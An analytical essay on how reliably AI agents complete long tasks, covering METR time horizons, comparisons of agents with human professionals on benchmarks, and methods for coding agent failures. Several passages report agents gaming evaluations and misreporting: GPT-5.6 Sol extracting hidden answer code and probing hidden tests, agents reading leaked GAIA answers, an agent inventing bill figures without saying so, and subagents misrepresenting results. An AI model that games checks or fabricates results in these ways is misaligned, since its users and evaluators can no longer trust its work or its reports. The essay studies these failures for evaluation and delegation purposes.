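A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, and METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

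Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, whatever has happened so far. If λ is that failure rate, or hazard, the chance of getting through t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon is the t at which this equals 0.5, so T₅₀ = ln 2 ÷ λ, or 0.693 ÷ λ. The 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 ÷ λ, or 0.223 ÷ λ. Dividing one by the other cancels λ and gives

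T₈₀ ÷ T₅₀ = 0.223 ÷ 0.693 = 0.322

Under this model, every agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours could do 97-minute tasks with 80% success, but only four-minute tasks with 99% success. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

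A task is a chain of subtasks, and failing one fails the whole task, just as one wrong formula makes a spreadsheet wrong. Ord took the good fit as a hint that agents at the time were poor at recovering from their earlier mistakes.

### Testing the model

The first measured 80% horizons were close to what a constant hazard predicts, but consistently shorter. They come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but the measured figure was 15 minutes. Across models, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times.

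The prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's older suite of tasks. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes, but the measured horizon was 27 minutes. Someone who relied on the formula would have delegated tasks more than three times too long.

The gap suggests that Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often, and long tasks less often, than an agent with a constant hazard would. Hamilton (2026) looked for such a pattern by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the constant-hazard model. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1, falls as the task goes on if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The shape was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

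This convinced Ord to give up his own hypothesis, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he accepted that the hazard probably falls. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. A lower shape value would have explained the wide gap between its two horizons, but its estimated shape was much like that of other agents. He thought noise might be the reason, since there is little data on any single model.

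### How human success falls with length

People's success also falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their chance of failing were the same in each minute of work, they would succeed on 25% of three-hour tasks, about 6% of six-hour tasks and under 1% of twelve-hour tasks.

People in the data still succeeded more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Ord predicts 12.5% for six-hour tasks and 6.25% for twelve-hour tasks, but he gets these figures by halving the success rate each time task length doubles, when under his rule it should be squared. The gap between people and the model is therefore wider than his paper states.

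The percentages below show what this means for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon. They assume a Weibull shape of 0.6 for the agent, where Ord sees most agents clustering, and 0.37 for the person.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Agent (shape 0.6) | Person (shape 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

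On these curves, people do worse than the agent on short tasks and better on very long ones. One explanation is that people are better at noticing and repairing their own errors. Another is that the human curve mixes people of different ability. The stronger people account for most successes on long tasks, which flattens the curve even if each person has a constant hazard. The curve implies that people with a horizon of an hour and a half fail about a quarter of eleven-minute tasks, which fits the second explanation better than the first.

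### Whether agents get worse as they go

The same doubt applies to the agents' curves, because tasks differ too. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on the hard half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. Its 50% horizon is then about three hours. Its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, but the simple formula predicts 58 minutes. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy tasks account for most of the successes at long lengths. The combined curve therefore looks like that of an agent whose hazard falls as a task goes on, even though this agent's hazard is constant on every task.

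Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao proves a general version of it. For curves like those METR fits, measuring success against task length cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Hamilton's shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with agents that get better, stay the same or get worse as they work.

Repeated runs can help to separate these cases. With a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding twice at a task is (e^(−λt))² = e^(−λ·2t), which is the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. This holds for every λ, so it also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. Zhao cites a measurement by Merlet Echavarría, who found it shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 on METR's older suite and 2.4 on the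 newer one. Runs of the same task therefore agree more than they would under a constant hazard, which points towards a rising hazard.

Zhao's own analysis gives some support to this. On the older suite, he found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models when he compared runs launched at different times. On the newer suite, he found such evidence for nine of ten models in his main analysis, but for none when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. He also points out that difficulty may grow faster than human time, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard as a two-hour one. His paper is a single-author preprint with many assumptions that he cannot test with the data, and I would not plan around a rising hazard on this evidence.

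If one mistake in the record makes the next more likely, the hazard rises during the task, but it need not rise if agents notice and repair their mistakes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes more, while older ones tended to repeat actions that had not worked. The comparison shows that recovery has improved, but not how often errors still compound.

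A direct test of whether errors compound would be to run the same task at several lengths and plant an error in some of the records. If the agent made more mistakes in the later steps than it did with a clean record, the planted error would be the cause. Zhao recommends experiments of this kind because success rates by task length cannot show whether one error leads to others. If errors do compound, it is better for a delegator to split a long job and inspect each part before the next one starts than to inspect everything at the end.

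### Where horizons stand

Horizons have grown quickly. The longest in METR's March 2025 paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, at 59 minutes. METR added GPT-5 that August, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and had added Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 11 hours. That is an elevenfold increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about a year, or a doubling roughly every three months. The original paper had found a doubling time of about seven months over the preceding years.

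In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated its figures for 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new figures lay within the old margins of error, but figures from the two suites should not be compared to measure progress. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long.

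High success rates are even harder to measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The estimate also depends heavily on the curve used, since Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own but, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. A published horizon is almost no help to an office that needs 99 in 100 invoices to be right, and the only good evidence is a trial on its own invoices.

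### Faulty keys, leaked answers and cheating

All these figures depend on the test grading work correctly. The 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench had wrong answers in the key, ambiguous instructions or similar defects. Rabanser and colleagues found significantly higher accuracy on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Calibration was also better on the sound tasks, since an agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the right answer five times and is marked wrong each time still counts as perfectly consistent.

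Leaked answers raise measured accuracy. When the Princeton group audited its harness for GAIA, it found three ways for agents to reach the answers. Each task's folder held a file that included the correct answer, the file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available online. The group found many cases of agents going straight to a known copy, and it has since closed all three routes. The audit also found faults that had lowered agents' scores, such as a missing software component that caused every task with an Excel file to fail.

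Cheating is harder to fix, because the agent finds the loophole itself. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

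The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of the three measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the range the suite can measure. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the loophole. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

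For delegation, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures, because a customer who gets a result by a forbidden route has not got the work they asked for. It is still a rough guide. METR believes that the task's wording and the harness's prompts also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in an office could be higher or lower than in the test. A buyer shown a horizon of several days in a sales presentation should ask how the vendor counted runs where the agent cheated, and whether anyone read the records to find them.

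## Giving agents and people the same work

Studies that give agents and people the same work provide the most direct evidence of which agent errors are atypical of people. These studies are scarce and mostly small, and researchers have seldom counted errors by type for both groups.

### Sixteen tasks for freelancers and agents

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a quarterly report and designing a company's landing page. For each task, they hired three freelancers who had relevant training and did that kind of work for a living, which gave 48 human runs. Four agents each did every task once, which gave 64 runs. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source harness OpenHands with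 either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2024 or 2025. Programs checked the work at several points in each task.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed correctly, the agents took 88.3% less time, or about seven minutes for every hour a freelancer took. Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39.

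People and agents went through much the same stages, but with different tools. The freelancers worked in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, where they could see what they were making. The agents wrote code for almost everything, including design. Code works well for cleaning a table of 10,000 rows, and is probably safer than editing by hand, but it works poorly for reading a scanned bill or noticing that a slide looks wrong. Several of the agents' errors came from visual tasks like these.

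In one task, the agent had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not extract the figures, so it made up plausible ones and delivered them in an Excel file, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The researchers' software, which summarises each run as a list of steps, described one step as writing a script to extract data from five receipts. The agent had invented all five entries, but a manager who read only the summary would have approved the work.

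However, when the researchers gave the agent the steps that people had followed, it opened the bills one by one, copied the data from each, combined the results and got the task right. At least part of the problem was therefore the agent's method rather than its ability to read the bills.

Another task came with a set of 10-Ks, the annual reports that American public companies file. The agent tried to read the PDFs, had trouble extracting the numbers, and abruptly switched to searching the web for 10-Ks, so it worked from different files. Since these filings are public, the switch may only have wasted time. An agent that did the same with a company's unpublished accounts could base its report on another company's figures.

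Agents also made less alarming errors, such as miscalculating, often because they had assumed something the instructions didn't say. One agent grouped entries by date without being asked. Agents also frequently failed to turn their work into Word or PowerPoint files, and some got stuck trying to find the right files in a shared drive. In one such case, a person collected the files and the agent then did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

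The freelancers often reread the instructions partway through a long task. The proficient ones also checked their intermediate results, as did some agents. The freelancers also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent produced a page that suited only a laptop.

These examples don't give a human error rate to compare with the agents' rate. Three freelancers did the bills task. Even if none of them invented a figure, three clean runs are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. Nobody believes that people invent figures that often, but that belief comes from general experience of colleagues, not from this study. Each agent also did each task only once, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would fail the same task consistently or only sometimes.

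The agents and freelancers also had different tools. The freelancers could use any software they liked, and 24.5% of the human runs involved AI tools. This makes the comparison useful for someone choosing between an agent and a freelancer, but a weaker test of which errors people make unaided.

### Blind comparison with experienced professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses harder tasks and stronger human work for comparison. Researchers at OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to build tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The main results cover 220 tasks, five for each occupation, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

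Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the unlabelled human and model deliverables and explained their choices. One comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. The win rates for GPT-5 and GPT-4o were 39.0% and 12.5%.

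Every task went through at least three rounds of human review, and five on average, with revisions in between. These reviews may have improved the professionals' deliverables as well as the requests. If so, the study compared reviewed human work with unreviewed model work.

The researchers sorted the graders' explanations to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide files they had promised, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, although every model sometimes miscalculated or made up data.

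These results can't show how often each type of error occurred, because each loss went into only one category. A report with an ugly layout and an invented figure counted once, under whichever fault the grader stressed. An ugly layout is also easier to notice than an invented figure.

GPT-5 made formatting errors that a professional would almost never let through. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers then added instructions telling the model to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. People make routine checks like this without being asked,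 so anyone comparing agents with people should find out whether the agent's instructions include them.

The tasks also overstate the models' ability in one respect, because the prompts spell out everything the model needs to know. In most jobs, finding that out is part of the work. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, by removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse. The professionals worked only from the full prompts, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done with the shortened ones.

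### How bad the losses were

A deliverable can lose a comparison because it is slightly less polished or because using it would hurt someone. To tell these apart, GDPval took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked additional experts to grade how severe each failure was.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of GPT-5's graded losses |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |
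| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the professional's was better | about 48% |
| Model better | The second expert disagreed with the first | about 23% |

The figures for "bad" and "acceptable" follow from the paper's total of 29% for the two worst grades. In nearly a quarter of the cases, the second expert preferred the model's work. This is roughly what we would expect if graders agree with each other 71% of the time, so many of the "failures" were matters of taste.

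GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, at most about one in 55 of all its deliverables were. At most 18% were bad or catastrophic. Both figures leave out dangerous errors in deliverables that won or tied, because the experts graded only the losses. A report with a wrong dosage could have beaten a correct one by being more persuasive.

GDPval gives no human rate of catastrophe because nobody graded the professionals' deliverables for severity. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5's rate whether the model was more dangerous than the professionals. Its rate would be about 18 times theirs if one in a thousand of their deliverables was catastrophic, but less than twice theirs if one in a hundred was. The graders already had both deliverables, so grading both for severity would have taken fairly little extra work.

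### Models from 2026

Models have improved a great deal on GDPval since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0%. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI published all these figures itself to launch its own products.

A score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the professional's work in about 15% of comparisons. The share of the model's deliverables that contained errors could be higher than 15%, because a deliverable can contain an error and still win, or lower, because some of the losing deliverables were perfectly usable.

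For someone deciding whether to delegate, the severity of the remaining losses matters more than the win rate. If 3% of those losses were still catastrophic, the overall rate of catastrophic losses would be about one in 220, a quarter of the 2025 figure. But there is no good reason to assume that share stayed the same. Developers may have fixed the ugly slides first because they are easy to see, which would make serious errors a larger share of the remaining losses.

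A newer model is not always better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and scores it with Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their results against each other. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra also took fewer turns per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45. The ratings compare models only with other models, so they don't show how either one compares with people.

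### Research questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that, unlike most office tasks, has no recognisable finish. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

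The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when their first experiments failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours after small tests, then spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no solution of the kind existed. Both had AI tools to review their drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

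The agents also broke simple rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have got them rejected. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Each agent left more than half of its $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

When the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, most of the same problems recurred, but the budget error was the opposite one. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

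It is less clear from the study what people would have done. The original authors had months to work and far more computing power than the agents. Their papers were also better than typical human work, because the researchers looked for high-quality papers and many human projects fail before submission. Rejection from NeurIPS is hardly human-atypical, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again. Human researchers also persist with failing ideas. The errors more likely to be human-atypical are those that needed no insight to avoid, such as ignoring a page limit or stopping after a bad review with time and money left.

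The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the same questions. The core team also disclosed that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Friendlier reviewers would probably also have given low scores, but two questions are too few to estimate a rate.

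Before the experiment, the team asked twelve of its collaborators to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the researchers found no evidence of this in the code and records. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Most respondents correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. A manager's intuition is unlikely to predict an agent's errors better than these specialists did.

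### Reading documents and using software

Two smaller tests cover more ordinary work. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, many of them scans of old printed tables. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 34.1% of the questions correctly on average, but three people who tried 30 of the questions were slower and less accurate than the agents.

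Only the people made typing errors, and only the agents failed to parse a document or refused to answer. With so few people and questions, a class of error could be missing from one side by chance. Still, the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. When the researchers gave the agents a cleaned-up, structured version of the documents, accuracy rose by 16.1% in relative terms, so reading the documents was part of the difficulty. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes a similar division in catching errors. The agents often found faults by going through code and logs, while the human noticed when a result made no physical sense.

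Human scores on questions about office files vary by program. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), people who used Office at work answered 78.6% of questions about Word files correctly, 68.3% for PowerPoint and only 45.9% for Excel. An agent that got half of the Excel questions right would have outscored them. The people were not specialists in the subjects of the files, which probably lowered their Excel scores the most, and only one person answered each question.

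On tasks in ordinary desktop programs, agents now match or beat the best-known human score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, while students scored 72.36% on the original tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

A comparison like this can easily go wrong if the agent sees the screen less clearly than a person would. OpenAI reports in a footnote that GPT-5.3-Codex first scored 64.7% on these tasks, then 74.0% after a new setting let it see screenshots at their original resolution. Before that, it had a worse view of the screen than any person would have. Some of its errors might have looked bizarre to someone with a sharp screen, but a person working from the same low-resolution screenshots could well have made them too.

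### Whether agents fail at what people find easy

If agents' errors were spread as evenly across easy and hard tasks as Schneier and Sanders suggested, knowing how hard a task is for people would not help in deciding whether to delegate it.

Task length is of some use in predicting where agents will do worse than people. In GDPval, models' win rates against professionals were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and they declined steadily as tasks got longer. Success in METR's tests also falls as human completion time rises. The GDPval result is more informative for comparing agents with people because the professionals did the long tasks too. Their work presumably also gets worse with length, yet the models' win rates against them still fell. Part of the decline could have other causes, such as long tasks requiring more files or coming from occupations where models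 do badly in general.

But completion time is only one kind of difficulty. Copying figures from 300 bills is easy but takes a person all day, while a tricky judgement can take two minutes. The agents in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study failed at reading bills and finding files in a shared drive, which people do without much thought. GPT-5 put black squares in its PDFs, and Opus 4.8 could run hundreds of experiments but could not keep to a nine-page limit. Kirgis and colleagues also point to SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that models have still not mastered, even though they get nearly full marks on much more technical tests.

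*ComponentBench* (2026) tests easy tasks that involve single operations on the parts of a web interface. Three people each attempted 278 tasks and completed all of them, typically in about two steps. On the tasks they solved, agents needed 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people, while the people differed from one another by only about 5%. Some of the extra actions are probably wrong clicks that the agent then corrected, though extra actions are not necessarily errors.

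Both findings can be true at once, as an invented example shows:

| | Ten-minute tasks | Four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fails | 5% | 50% |
| People fail | 0.5% | 25% |
| Ratio | 10 | 2 |

Like people, the agent fails far more often on the long tasks, so how hard a task is for people predicts the agent's failures well. But the errors that would be unusual for a person are the ones on the short tasks, which people hardly ever fail. A manager who reviewed only the four-hour tasks would miss these errors.

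How hard people find a task is thus a fair guide to how well agents do on average, but agents still do badly on some tasks that people find easy. The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers distinguish steps that a program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, from steps that depend on looking at something, such as reading a scanned bill. That distinction may be a better guide to which easy tasks agents do badly. It was a judgement based on 2025 agents, and agents have since improved at some of these tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's models went from 47.3% with GPT-5.2 to 75.0% with GPT-5.4. Reading professional documents seems to be improving more slowly. On a test of that skill, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in only 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although no people took the test for comparison.

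An office can check for such pockets by including some trivially easy items in its trial, along with a few that are blurred, missing or in an awkward format. A trial of only hard cases will miss the errors a person would be least likely to make.

### Which side makes which errors

The table sorts the error classes by whether agents or people seem to make them more often. Most entries are based on a handful of people or on examples without counts, and none supports a precise ratio.

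| Error class | More common in | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing data that is hard to read | Agents | Bills task in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*; made-up data from every model in GDPval | Thin: no human counts, models from 2025 |
| Replacing the user's files with others | Agents | 10-K example in the same study | Very thin: one example |
| Failing to find, read or convert files | Agents | The same study; *OfficeQA Pro* | Moderate |
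| Broken layout | Agents | GPT-5's PDFs and slides in GDPval | Moderate for 2025, unknown for later models |
| Ignoring explicit instructions | Agents | Reasons for losses in GDPval; page limits in Kirgis and colleagues | Moderate, though people do this too |
| Sticking to a failing approach | Agents | Kirgis and colleagues | Thin: two questions, reviewers not blind |
| Misreading the request | Possibly similar | Students on WebArena; agents in the office tasks | Thin: different tasks |
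| Stopping too early | Possibly similar | Students on VisualWebArena; agents in Kirgis and colleagues | Thin: different tasks |
| Typing slips | People | *OfficeQA Pro*; the X-ray experiments | Thin: very few people |
| Catastrophic errors | Unknown | Severity grades for GPT-5's losses in GDPval | No human rate |

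## Sorting failures into classes: which are common

An office may know that its agent fails on 20% of invoices without knowing what its reviewers should look for. Rereading the amounts will catch a misread figure, but not an invoice the agent never noticed or a lookup that failed because a supplier's website was down. To find out which kinds of failure are common, researchers assign each failure to a class from a written list, a process they call coding.

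Several groups sorted agent failures into classes in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree about which classes are most common. This is partly because agents fail differently in different jobs, but much of the disagreement comes from how each group chose and labelled its cases.

### Choosing a unit and writing a codebook

A run can contain several errors, so coders have to decide whether to count runs or errors. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) counted failure episodes, each consisting of one fault with its symptom and context. They found 1,196 episodes, about 2.6 per source, in 467 discussions and code changes on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss its faults. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted publicly reported incidents and gave each one every class that applied, so their percentages add up to more than 100.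 For an office, it is simplest to give each failed run one class and note any other errors.

The codebook defines each class, gives examples and explains how to tell it from similar classes. It is best to write it after reading some runs. For *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators noted every failure they saw in runs from three domains and built their classes from the notes. They then stopped changing the definitions, coded the remaining runs and went back over the earlier ones.

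Li and colleagues merged labels for the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but needed different remedies. A failed tool call can belong to any of three groups in their scheme. If the agent made up one of the inputs, the failure is the agent's. If the request was valid but the service was down, the cause lies outside the agent. If the service returned garbled data and the agent used it without checking, the failure is mixed. In a sample of 50 episodes, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of those 17 failures had causes outside the agent, and programmers had fixed all ten without changing the agent.

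Each label also needs evidence. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) used a language model to label failures and required it to cite a log entry for every claim and to separate confirmed errors from suspected ones. Human labelers need the same rules, because it is easy to think of a plausible cause that the log doesn't support.

### Coding twice

Two people should code the same sample without seeing each other's labels. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because coders who use one class for nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

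κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 failures into "agent" and "outside" and agree on 82 of them. If each coder labeled half the cases "agent", they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. If each labeled 90 cases "agent", they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and kappa is 0. Researchers usually call values between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate and values between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial.

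A low kappa usually means that the definitions need work. In Li and colleagues' pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous cases near the boundaries between classes. They rewrote the codebook, and a second person later coded 150 of the GitHub episodes independently. Kappa was then 0.65 for the type of failure and 0.71 for whether the agent or something outside it was responsible.

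The sample also has to be large enough to rank the classes. If 40% of 30 failures belong to one class, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. With 200 failures, it is about 7.

### Finding the first error that mattered

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents to measure how long an error can stay hidden. They marked three points in each run: the decisive error, which determined the failure; lock-in, after which the agent made no successful recovery; and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12, and a visible sign by about step 16. Someone classifying failures who looked only at the steps around the visible sign would often miss the cause.

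Working backwards is therefore better. The coder starts from the wrong result, finds the step that produced it, and checks whether that step was reasonable given the information the agent had at the time. If that information was already wrong, the coder traces it to its source. The search ends at the earliest error from which the agent did not recover, which is the definition *AgentRx* uses.

Careful coders can still choose different steps as the cause of a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure from its decisive step. The origin is the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, and the decisive step is the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose an agent opens the wrong folder at step 3 and ignores a warning about it at step 9. The origin is step 3, but heeding the warning would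 also have prevented the failure, so another coder might choose step 9.

People agree well on whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judging runs by three agents reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. Locating the root cause of a failure is harder. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each pick the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in only 766 runs (51%), and people had to settle 384.

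### One failed run, coded

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company in which nobody gives the agent a task. The agent reads an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, lists the work the employee owes, and carries out each item in a separate session.

In one run, a colleague asks the employee in a private chat which jobs in an experiment failed, with the reason and exit code for each, and adds that they still haven't received anything about it by email. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the task as finding the failed jobs and reporting their reasons and exit codes, but doesn't mention email. It uses 36 of its 51 tool calls to search chats and the experiment's records, examines the two of five jobs that failed, and sends a correct answer to the private chat. It scores zero because it never sends an email.

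One coder could label this "wrong channel" and place the error at call 45. Chen and colleagues count it this way because their rules treat any failure on a task the agent found as an execution failure. A good argument for this label is that the agent had looked through chats at the start of the session, probably including the original message, and could have noticed that the colleague wanted an email.

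A second coder could label it "lost requirement" and place the error in the task list, where the words "by email" disappeared. Chen and colleagues trace the failure to that point in their commentary on the run. Li and colleagues' rules would also support this label, because they give preference to the stage that introduced the defect if the record shows it. To fix the error, the first coder would have the agent check the channel before sending, while the second would have it copy the original wording into the task list.

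A third coder might attribute the failure to the request, because the colleague never wrote "email me the answer" and many people would reply to a chat message in the chat. An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 did send an email, so the hint was clear enough for one agent, but no people did the task, so we don't know whether they would have taken the hint.

The coders can settle the first disagreement by adding a rule to the codebook, such as "if a requirement drops out between steps, code the step where it dropped out". Without such a rule, the same failure would count as an execution failure in one study and an understanding failure in another.

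### What the main counts found

Li and colleagues attributed 618 of the 1,196 failures they found on GitHub to the agent, 568 (nearly half) to outside conditions and 10 to both. The most common type was failure of an external tool or API (the interface through which one program calls another), with 315 cases. The agent's misuse of tools came second, with 178.

The same researchers also coded 397 failures described in published papers, where tools were much less prominent. Reasoning was the ability most often involved, in 28% of the paper records compared with 11% of the GitHub episodes. In the most common single type of failure, with 34 records, the agent misinterpreted what it observed. Planning failures came next with 32, compared with only eight among the GitHub episodes.

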